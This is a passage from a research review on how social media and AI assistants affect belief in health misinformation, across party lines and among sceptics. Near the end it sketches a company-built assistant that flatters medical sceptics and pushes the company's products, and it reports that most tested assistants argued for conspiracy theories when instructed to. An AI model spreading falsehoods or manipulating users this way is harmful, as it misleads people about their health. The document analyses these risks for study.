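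Late disclosure did more damage to trust in the agency itself. Participants who learned about the AI afterwards rated the CDC's trustworthiness 0.50 points lower than those who had known from the start. The paper reports that disclosure lowered the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but also that early disclosure did not harm it. Both can be true if the 0.18 is an average over everyone who learned about the AI, including the late group. If the three groups were the same size, the late group would account for nearly all of the drop.

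An agency that doesn't disclose its use of AI therefore keeps its posts credible but risks losing trust, which could also affect its vaccine advice. Every post in the experiment was accurate, so lowering the posts' credibility only harmed readers. The results cover only the "true posts" column of the table above, so they cannot show whether the same badge would have protected anyone from a false post.

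### Corrections from AI accounts

AI can also correct false posts. Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025), in *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation*, showed parents a thread that looked like one on Reddit, a discussion site. The 1,576 parents in the analysis did not have children who were fully vaccinated against HPV. In the thread, one user wrote that the vaccine raises the risk of multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases. Either an account called "AI_checker" or an ordinary user then corrected the claim, and the wording was the same in both cases.

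Parents rated the claim on a five-point scale, which the researchers reversed so that higher scores meant more accurate beliefs. The average was 3.53 after the AI account's correction, 3.34 after the user's, and 3.26 among parents who saw no thread. Only the difference between the AI account's correction and no thread was statistically significant. The 0.19 difference between the two corrections was small enough to be due to chance, so the study does not show that the AI account corrected beliefs better than the user. Neither correction changed attitudes to the vaccine.

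In longer versions of the thread, another user replied that children who are not having sex don't need the vaccine. Depending on the version, the AI account then repeated its first correction, the AI account answered the new point, a user answered it, or nobody did. Parents who saw any of these versions did not have statistically significantly more accurate beliefs about either myth than parents who had seen nothing.

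Average accuracy on the autoimmune claim was between 3.42 and 3.50 in the longer threads, 0.16 to 0.24 points above the group that saw nothing. With about 225 parents in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect differences that small, so the null result leaves open whether the correction kept much of its effect or had none. For the second myth, there was no sign that any reply helped, and a tailored answer did no better than a repeated one. Many parents had not noticed who was speaking, since only 46% to 60% correctly recalled the source of the first correction.

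Video corrections gave a similar result, with a clearer difference in trust. *AI Can Correct but Not Convince* describes an experiment in which 996 people watched a TikTok-style video containing a common health myth. Most then saw one of 16 debunking videos, while a control group saw none. The presenter was a scientist or an influencer, looked human or AI-generated, and spoke neutrally or emotionally. Human and AI presenters both reduced belief in the myth by about 25% compared with no correction, which would lower a belief of 60 on a 0 to 100 scale to 45.

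Viewers nevertheless found human presenters more credible and trustworthy, and were more willing to share their videos. People who tended to defer to AI showed no such preference. An AI video that persuades each viewer as well as a human-presented one may still reach fewer people because fewer share it, though AI also makes it cheap to produce many more videos. It made no difference whether the presenter was a scientist or an influencer, which suggests that the content mattered more than the apparent speaker. Sharevski's small TikTok test had also found little sign that seeing ChatGPT on screen makes viewers suspicious.

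How an AI argues may also matter. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) compared corrections based on evidence with those based on authority, and found that AI lost credibility when it appealed to authority. That fits the conspiracy experiments, in which AI persuaded people mainly through facts.

### Assistants that check posts

Readers can also ask an assistant whether a post is true. Early results were poor, though they concerned political news and an old model. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by people.

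ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. But it labeled only three of the 20 true ones as true and four as false, and gave uncertain verdicts on the other 13. Human fact-checks improved discernment by 18 percentage points, almost entirely by raising belief in true headlines. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve it. They lowered belief by about 13 points in the true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled as false, and raised belief by 9 points in the false headlines on which its verdict was uncertain. The experiment does not show that people ignore a correct verdict because it comes from AI, since the two kinds of fact-check differed so much in accuracy.

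Some experiments suggest that fact-checks remain persuasive when readers know AI was involved. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people in total and found that fact-checks improved discernment even when readers knew this. Making AI fact-checks accurate is the harder problem. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 newer models on more than 6,000 political claims and concluded that the models still need evidence selected for them, even when they can reason and search the web.

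Users on X now routinely check posts by tagging the assistant Grok in a reply, often with the words "is this true?", and its answer appears publicly under the question. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, another assistant, between February and September 2025. Most of the posts being checked were about politics, economics and current events.

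The same team also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made their beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies, but reactions split along party lines when participants knew the fact-checks came from Grok. In a later version of the paper, Grok's verdicts matched those of professional fact-checkers on 57.9% of 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%, so a mismatch is not necessarily Grok's mistake.

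Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied a sample of 47,899 requests for Grok to fact-check posts on X, made in January and February 2026. They compared Grok with Community Notes, a system in which X users write corrections and other users vote on whether to display them. Of the posts that Grok called true or false, it judged 51% to be true. For health posts the figure was just under 50%, so people who doubted a health claim enough to ask seem to have been wrong about half the time. This estimate relies on Grok's own verdicts. The researchers also ran a sample of the posts through Perplexity, whose verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

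Grok typically replied within a minute. Only 4.7% of the 723 doubted health posts ever displayed a Community Note, and those notes usually took several hours to appear. Community Notes can correct people who believe a false claim but not people who doubt a true one, because X does not display notes that confirm a post. Grok does both, though only 30% of its answers gave a link or named a source that readers could check.

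*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges on X from spring 2025 and found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who asked. In that respect, a public reply from Grok is more like an answer in a private chat than a post. Users asked Grok to verify something in about 18% of the requests, and about 9% of the exchanges touched on health. Neither study of Grok's use on X measured whether users believed the answers.

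### A test of label rules

Existing studies tend to vary who made a post, or measure how people react to an AI label, without also measuring belief in true and false health claims. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), for example, measures how credible people find posts with fully AI-generated, partly AI-generated and other pictures, so it compares posts by origin, not accuracy. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, compared human, AI and joint fact-checks of health and social topics, but they set out to measure perceived quality and attitudes.

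A decisive test would show everyone the same 20 health posts, half true and half false. AI would write half of the true posts and half of the false ones, and people would write the rest. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of five rules.

| Rule | What it would test |
|---|---|
| No labels | How well people tell true from false unaided |
| An AI label on every AI post | What full compliance with an origin rule would achieve |
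| An AI label on a third of AI posts | What current coverage achieves, including any effect on unlabeled posts |
| An AI label plus a warning that nobody has verified the claim | The double label that Lin and Zhang propose |
| A short verdict with evidence on every post, true or false, whoever wrote it | Whether information about accuracy works better than information about origin |

Participants would rate their belief in each claim from 0 to 100 before reading, immediately afterwards and a month later. The effect of a rule is its group's discernment after reading minus that of the group without labels, so a helpful rule would have a positive effect. For the label in Lin and Zhang's experiment, the difference is −0.92 on their five-point scale.

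If discernment scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 400 people in each of the five groups, or 2,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. They could add a sixth group of 400 who get the same 20 claims, with identical wording, from an assistant in a private chat. Comparing that group with the one that sees unlabeled posts would directly test the effect of the channel.

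## Partisans and audiences for alternative narratives

An average effect can hide large differences between readers, as Lin and Zhang found when they compared people with different attitudes to AI. Readers also differ in their politics, their trust in doctors, and their taste for alternative narratives, which are accounts of events opposed to the mainstream or official one. These differences may help explain who picks up false health claims online, and whether an AI source makes such people more or less willing to listen.

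Researchers have mostly studied social media by tracking what people post and like, and AI assistants by running experiments on source labels. Neither kind of study showed the same partisans the same claims in both a feed and a chat, so any comparison of how the two channels affect partisans is an inference.

### Seeing, engaging with and believing a claim

Suppose four people watch a mother's video that contains misinformation about her son's injection. One agrees with it and clicks "like", a nurse writes a comment rebutting it, and a third person sends it to friends as a joke. The fourth believes it but scrolls on. A researcher who counts interactions would find three people engaging with misinformation, only one of whom believes it, and would miss the fourth person, who also believes it.

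Political groups can differ at each of these steps. If 30% of group A see a false claim and 10% of those who see it believe it, 3% of the group believe it. If only 10% of group B see the claim but 30% of those who see it believe it, 3% of that group also believe it. Reducing group A's exposure to group B's level would cut group A's share of believers to 1%. Making group B as sceptical as group A would cut group B's share to 1% too. A study that measures only exposure, or only belief, cannot show which change a group needs.

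### COVID-19 links on Twitter

Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2021), in *Partisan Asymmetries in Exposure to Misinformation*, tried to separate what people see from what they share. They collected tweets about COVID-19 from January to July 2020 and analysed about 350,000 users in the United States. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news outlets, to score each linked website from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and from 0 (very unreliable) to 1 (very reliable). The journal *Nature* scored 1 for reliability, and the website Natural Cures scored 0.2.

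For each user, the researchers averaged the reliability of the websites in the user's own tweets. They could not observe anyone's feed, so they estimated what a user saw from the links posted by accounts that the user had retweeted. They then calculated

excess reliability = reliability of links shared − reliability of links seen

A negative number means that a user passes on less reliable material than they receive.

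Conservatives were more likely than liberals to see and to share links to unreliable sites, and moderate liberals saw links to the most reliable sites. But the correlation between a user's political score and the reliability of the links they shared was only −0.20, so politics accounted for about 4% of the variation between users. The links people shared were more closely related to the links they saw, with a correlation of 0.50 for reliability and 0.61 for political leaning.

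Hardliners on both sides shared less reliable links than they saw, and the gap was larger for liberals. This is compatible with the finding that conservatives shared more misinformation. For example, if a hardline liberal sees links with an average reliability of 0.75 and shares links that average 0.5, while a conservative sees 0.5 and shares 0.45, the liberal's drop is larger but the conservative still shares less reliable links. Moderates, who made up most of the sample, tended to share more reliable links than they saw.

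Users who shared mostly unreliable links posted more original tweets than other users (an average of 57 each against 39) but received fewer retweets (about 49 against 62). A small, active group can therefore make a false claim look more popular than it is.

The method probably exaggerates some of these patterns, and none of the figures measure belief. People retweet accounts they like, so estimating exposure from retweets makes users' feeds look more like their own posts than they are. The ratings also apply to whole websites. Media Bias/Fact Check rated both CNN and Fox News "mixed" for reliability, so someone who linked to an accurate CNN story about hospital beds scored worse than someone who linked to the BBC. Because many partisan outlets have middling or low ratings, part of the link between partisanship and sharing unreliable sources comes from the scoring system.

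### Who liked invented stories in Italy

People who avoid mainstream news often say they want to escape manipulation. Mocanu, Rossi and colleagues (2014) found in *Collective attention in the age of (mis)information* that such people were especially likely to approve of made-up stories. They studied how 2.3 million Italian Facebook users interacted with 50 public pages in the six months up to February 2013. Twenty-six pages offered alternative news, 16 belonged to political movements and eight to mainstream newspapers. One alternative page linked vaccines to autism, and another recommended bicarbonate as a cure for cancer.

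The researchers sorted users by the kind of page whose posts they liked most, and labeled only those with a clear preference. They ignored comments because comments can be hostile. They then examined a parody page whose 2,788 posts all contained false information. One post claimed that the Senate had voted to spend 134 billion euros on finding jobs for politicians who lost their seats. Users shared it about 35,000 times in under a month, and a political debate page reposted it with its own commentary.

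Of the 1,279 labeled users who liked the parody posts, 56% preferred alternative news, while the other two groups made up 26% and 18%. Alternative pages received about 35% of all likes in the data. If labeled users were divided in the same proportions as the likes, people who preferred alternative news were about 1.6 times as common among those who liked the parodies as among labeled users in general.

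That is a moderate difference, and it may have causes other than gullibility. The parodies imitated alternative news and political activism, so they were more likely to reach people who already followed such pages. Some people who clicked "like" must also have understood the joke. The posts were mostly political, and someone who half believes a story about greedy senators may still be careful about cancer treatment.

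About a quarter of the people who interacted with alternative news pages also interacted with mainstream newspapers. Discussions of posts from the two sources lasted about equally long.

### Why people follow claims they do not believe

Gettr is a social network launched in July 2021 that promised users freedom from censorship. For *"Gettr-ing" Deep Insights from the Social Network Gettr*, Sharevski, Pieroni and colleagues (2022) collected 6.8 million Gettr posts in early 2022 and found much praise for Donald Trump mixed with conspiracy theories. They also asked 124 American account holders open-ended questions. Of these, 40 leaned right, 42 were moderate, 29 leaned left and 13 were apolitical.

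Right-leaning and moderate participants had mostly joined because they objected to moderation on Twitter and Facebook. One right-leaning participant had lost access to a Facebook account several times over posts about COVID-19. Left-leaning participants had mostly joined out of curiosity about the other side. One wrote, "I don't believe or trust anything on that site," and another took screenshots of far-right posts to laugh at with friends. Exceptions included a left-leaning participant who had joined because Twitter was banning radical feminists.

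When the right-leaning participants compared information on Gettr with information on other social networks, about three-quarters of the networks they named were mainstream. But one participant said Gettr was the only social network where they got certain news about COVID-19 vaccines. Someone in that position may see a false claim there without seeing any response to it.

For a second project, *Folk Models of Misinformation on Social Media*, Sharevski, Pieroni and colleagues (2022) asked 235 Americans how they understood the word "misinformation". Few defined it simply as false information, as a dictionary would. The most common view was that misinformation is a weapon in political arguments, in which each side picks the facts that suit it. The next most common was that it is facts taken out of context, and participants who held this view often gave health examples, such as vaccines and the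 side effects of medicines. Others described it as propaganda from governments or media companies, and a small group treated it as entertainment.

The second view fits the harm that Allen and colleagues traced to misleading but unflagged headlines on Facebook. People who hold this view may be better prepared for such headlines than people who look only for lies.

Sharevski and colleagues cite the Gettr responses in the second paper when they write that misinformation is equally attractive to left-leaning and moderate users. That is true only in the sense that these users also seek it out. A liberal who reads Gettr to mock it adds to the page views, and may spread a claim by sharing a screenshot, but does not believe it. The participants came from websites that pay people to take part in studies, and the researchers did not test whether their beliefs changed. People who visit a site to laugh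 at its claims could still come to believe some of them through the illusory truth effect.

### Vaccine myths by party

Belief differs by party in the United States. In its May 2026 poll, KFF asked about four false vaccine claims. It placed 44% of Republicans, 31% of independents and 18% of Democrats in the "mixed middle", the group whose answers were an unsure mix of "true" and "false". Each party's margin of error is about five points, so the gap between Republicans and Democrats is far too large to be due to chance.

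The mixed middle measures uncertainty, and most Republicans were not in it. Among all adults, 55% rejected all four claims and only 8% accepted all four. Uncertainty also varied in ways that party does not explain. It was more common among Hispanic adults (40%) and Black adults (35%) than among white adults (28%), and among people without a college degree (36%) than among graduates (23%). Among parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended vaccine for their children, the share was 45%.

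These are probably the people whom social media and AI assistants could influence most, since GPT-4o could either raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory among people who were unsure about it. If vaccine myths work the same way, Republicans would be the group most helped or harmed by what assistants and posts in their feeds tell them about vaccines, depending on whether it is accurate.

Republicans and Democrats differ much less in how they respond to doctors they meet in person. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* reports that Republicans were slightly less likely than Democrats to trust emergency-room doctors and follow their advice (regression coefficient −0.03). The coefficient for Trump voters compared with Biden voters was about −0.05. If the trust scale ran from 0 to 1, these gaps are three and five points out of 100. The difference between conservatives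 and liberals was not statistically significant.

Trust in government health advice is low in both parties. In January 2026, soon after the federal government announced changes to its vaccine schedule, a KFF poll found that only 51% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 40% of Republicans had at least some confidence in federal health agencies to recommend childhood vaccines. About half the public therefore starts out with little trust in official health messages, which is one reason to ask whether an AI source would be more persuasive.

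### Trust in medical AI by party

Researchers long expected conservatives to be more suspicious than liberals of AI in medicine. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (2025) cites early evidence that conservatives were unusually averse to AI diagnosis, and its researchers predicted that Republicans would distrust AI-assisted care more.

By late 2025, that had reversed. Rader, Gertz and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics*, surveyed about 3,100 US adults in May 2023 and a similar number in November 2025. On average, comfort with AI-led primary care and therapy fell by a point or less, but the parties moved in opposite directions, as the table shows in percentage points.

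| View of generative AI in health care | Change among Democrats | Change among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| It is better than clinicians at diagnosis | −0.1 | +10.3 |
| It is better at avoiding bias | −10.1 | +7.1 |
| Comfortable with AI-led primary care | −9.0 | +5.3 |
| Comfortable with AI-led therapy | −5.4 | +4.8 |

Democrats viewed medical AI more favourably than Republicans did in 2023, but the reverse was true in 2025. Urban-rural differences did not explain this change. Rader and colleagues suspect that medical AI is becoming a marker of political identity, as vaccination did.

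The two surveys had different respondents, so they do not show how many individuals changed their minds. Some people who called themselves Democrats in 2023 may have called themselves Republicans by 2025 and kept the same opinion of AI. The respondents also came from an online platform and were not a random sample. But all four measures show the same split, which makes a chance result less likely.

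The second row is the most relevant to false beliefs because it is close to the machine heuristic. Republicans are more inclined than before to see AI as less biased than a clinician, and their party has more people in the mixed middle on vaccines. An AI assistant might therefore influence them more than a doctor's post would, whether or not the assistant is accurate. But being comfortable with an AI doctor does not necessarily mean believing what ChatGPT writes about measles, and KFF's March 2026 report on AI and health breaks down trust in AI by whether people use it, not by party.

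### Whether an AI source reduces partisan bias

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it suits one's identity or existing beliefs. For example, a Republican and a Democrat may each accept the same COVID-19 fact-check only if it helps their own side. *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang, 2023) tested whether the stated source changes this by showing 645 people fact-checks credited to human experts, AI, a crowd of ordinary users, or experts working with AI.

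Partisans judged fact-checks from human experts by whether they suited their party. This bias was significantly weaker when the label named AI or the crowd. Adding human experts to the AI brought the bias back, which suggests that readers were reacting to the involvement of people who might have political motives.

The bias in such an experiment is the credibility rating of a welcome fact-check minus that of an unwelcome one. It can shrink for different reasons, as these invented ratings on a seven-point scale show.

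| Stated source | Welcome fact-check | Unwelcome fact-check | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| AI, if readers become more open | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| AI, if readers become more doubtful | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

In the last row, people trust the corrections they liked somewhat less and find unwelcome ones no more convincing than before. That outcome is plausible, because readers in the experiments with doctors, nurses and professors tended to rate the same advice somewhat lower when it came from AI. A smaller partisan bias is therefore weaker evidence of better beliefs than it may seem.

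*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,061 people received arguments against their own position on divisive issues. Participants were more receptive when they thought the arguments came from AI, which they saw as less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than a human source. Stanford GSB, Tormala's business school, reports in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that he had expected this. Other teams had found that AI and human messages persuade about equally well when readers do not know who wrote them, so any advantage for AI had to come from the label.

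Being receptive means being willing to hear and consider the other side, not necessarily agreeing with it. The issues were political, and a parent worried about a child's safety may want more than an absence of bias. Still, the result suggests a more specific role for the machine heuristic than the experiments on health advice did. People may rate an AI slightly below a doctor when they don't disagree with the advice, yet resent it less than a person when it contradicts them.

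*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) also found that ChatGPT's verdicts on the accuracy of political headlines had a similar effect on liberals, moderates and conservatives. The 1,000 participants rated the accuracy of 21 headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw ChatGPT's verdicts, while others saw ratings of the coverage's political slant from Ground News, a news comparison service. Another group saw the slant ratings reversed, and a control group saw neither. People gave the Ground News ratings weight when a headline matched their politics and discounted them when it did not.

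This comparison favours ChatGPT because readers can use its accuracy verdicts to decide whether to believe a story, whereas a slant rating shows which side the story supports. Partisans would probably react differently to the two kinds of information even if both came from the same source. The experiment had no group that saw accuracy verdicts from people, so it cannot show how much of ChatGPT's advantage came from its being a machine.

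Readers' politics still made some difference. ChatGPT's approval helped a headline more when it suited their views, and liberals reacted more strongly than conservatives when ChatGPT called a headline inaccurate. Among headlines ChatGPT called "somewhat accurate", people were nearly twice as willing to share those from their own side. Likes and shares, which the researchers varied at random, had no significant effect on perceived accuracy.

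Other experiments have found firmer limits. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, an automated system corrected misinformation about gun control. People's existing views predicted whether they still endorsed the misinformation afterwards, especially when they had little trust in AI or had read that the system was not very accurate. They seemed to use the system's weaknesses as an excuse to dismiss corrections they disliked. Many people have heard that chatbots make things up, so they can use the same excuse when an assistant contradicts them about a vaccine.

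How a source argues may matter more than its politics. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment in which 3,231 people in Britain and the United States read counterarguments on the issue they cared about most. Evidence and a respectful tone made them more open to other views, but whether the argument came from supporters of their own party or the other side made no significant difference. Evidence and respect are uncommon in comment sections but easy to build into an AI assistant.

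### Medical sceptics and conspiracy believers

Distrust of medicine is distinct from party loyalty. In an experiment with a nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT, Landrum and colleagues measured this distrust by asking whether people agreed with statements such as "home remedies are often better than those prescribed by a doctor". People who agreed saw the sources differently from those who disagreed, but how people had voted did not significantly change how they judged each source's advice about freezing eggs, the one politically sensitive subject in the experiment.

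More sceptical participants rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18). They also rated the human nurse as slightly less competent, but that correlation (−0.08) could be due to chance. The negative correlation was clearer for the human nurse's benevolence, a scale that covered honesty and bias (−0.13). More sceptical participants did not rate ChatGPT higher on either scale.

These effects are small. By a rough calculation, a person one standard deviation more sceptical than average would rate the AI nurse's competence about 0.25 points higher on the seven-point scale and the human nurse's about 0.10 points lower. The human nurse led by 0.78 points on average, so her lead among these sceptics would still be about 0.43. The AI nurse would catch up only among people more than two standard deviations more sceptical than average, or one or two people in 100 if scepticism follows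 a bell curve. The analysis was also exploratory, so another team should repeat it before anyone bases a health campaign on it.

Landrum and colleagues suggest that sceptics like AI because it is outside the medical hierarchy and lets them feel they have worked out the answer themselves. But this would also apply to ChatGPT, which sceptics did not rate any higher. Perhaps they value medical knowledge and object only to the people and institutions that control it, in which case an AI trained on medical data would suit them better than a general chatbot.

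People who believe in conspiracy theories can also trust a chatbot. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies by Shreya Dubey and colleagues. Their chatbot, Infobot, offered four headlines that reflected mainstream climate science and four that opposed climate action or called climate change a hoax. Participants chose which summaries to read. In the first study, the 84 people with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than the 93 people with weak ones did. The second study, with only 58 people, found the same for conspiracy beliefs about climate change.

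Conspiracy believers who trusted the chatbot were not necessarily interested in the science. In the first study, conspiracy believers opened about as many mainstream summaries as other participants did, but spent less time reading them than the alternative ones. The researchers did not compare Infobot with a human editor offering the same selection, so believers may have liked the balance and cared little that a machine provided it. Dubey acknowledges that presenting both sides of a settled question as equals could make misinformation look respectable. A chatbot that gave vaccine science and the autism myth equal space might win doubters' trust in the same way, but give them more reason to doubt vaccines.

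These findings seem to be contradicted by the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, in which people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine rated an AI as less neutral than a supposed human. This may be partly because Moon's experiment compared the AI with experts and Landrum's compared it with a nurse, while Ballot's compared it with a person who had no obvious stake in the matter.

The AI's behavior may matter as well. Infobot never argued with anyone, whereas Ballot's chatbot contradicted its partner throughout the conversation. People may call an AI neutral until it disagrees with them about something important. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek's results count against this, since participants stayed more open to an AI that disagreed with them, but they were reading a message, which is less confrontational than three rounds of debate.

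### Assistants for one side

Companies could also build assistants for people who already share a point of view, as Gettr did with a social network. There is little direct evidence on how such products affect health beliefs. Among the large assistants, Grok comes closest, because many people associate its owner, Elon Musk, with the political right. Renault and colleagues also found that partisans disagreed about its fact-checks. But Tiller's audit found no significant difference between Grok's answers and those of its rivals.

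PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports an experiment that comes closer to testing a one-sided assistant. Participants read AI summaries of historical events, and summaries with a conservative framing made readers' opinions more conservative, mainly among those who already leaned conservative. One of the researchers thought the summaries worked because few people knew much about the events, and that summaries of famous events would probably have had no effect.

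Applied to health, this suggests that a slanted assistant would influence opinions about a new drug or an unfamiliar virus more than opinions about the measles vaccine, which most people have had years to think about. It would also mostly push people further in the direction they already leaned. The harm would depend on who used it. Committed opponents of vaccination can't become much more opposed, but a parent with mixed views who started using the assistant for its friendly tone could change their mind considerably.

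A company could use several of the effects above in an assistant aimed at people who prefer home remedies. Medical sceptics might see a specialised health AI as competent, and giving alternative views equal space might earn their trust. The company could then instruct the model to recommend the company's products. Most of the assistants that Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested would argue for conspiracy theories when instructed to. No experiment has tested these steps together, and people who trust an assistant's tone may still balk at its advice about their own child.

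Political rivalry between assistants could also make the accurate ones less persuasive. Before discussing policy with ChatGPT, some participants in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* read a short message implying that it was biased against their party. The stronger version of this message cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. The standard conversation in *Just the Facts* lowered confidence in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points. If the same proportional cut applied there, the conversation would lower confidence by about eight points instead.
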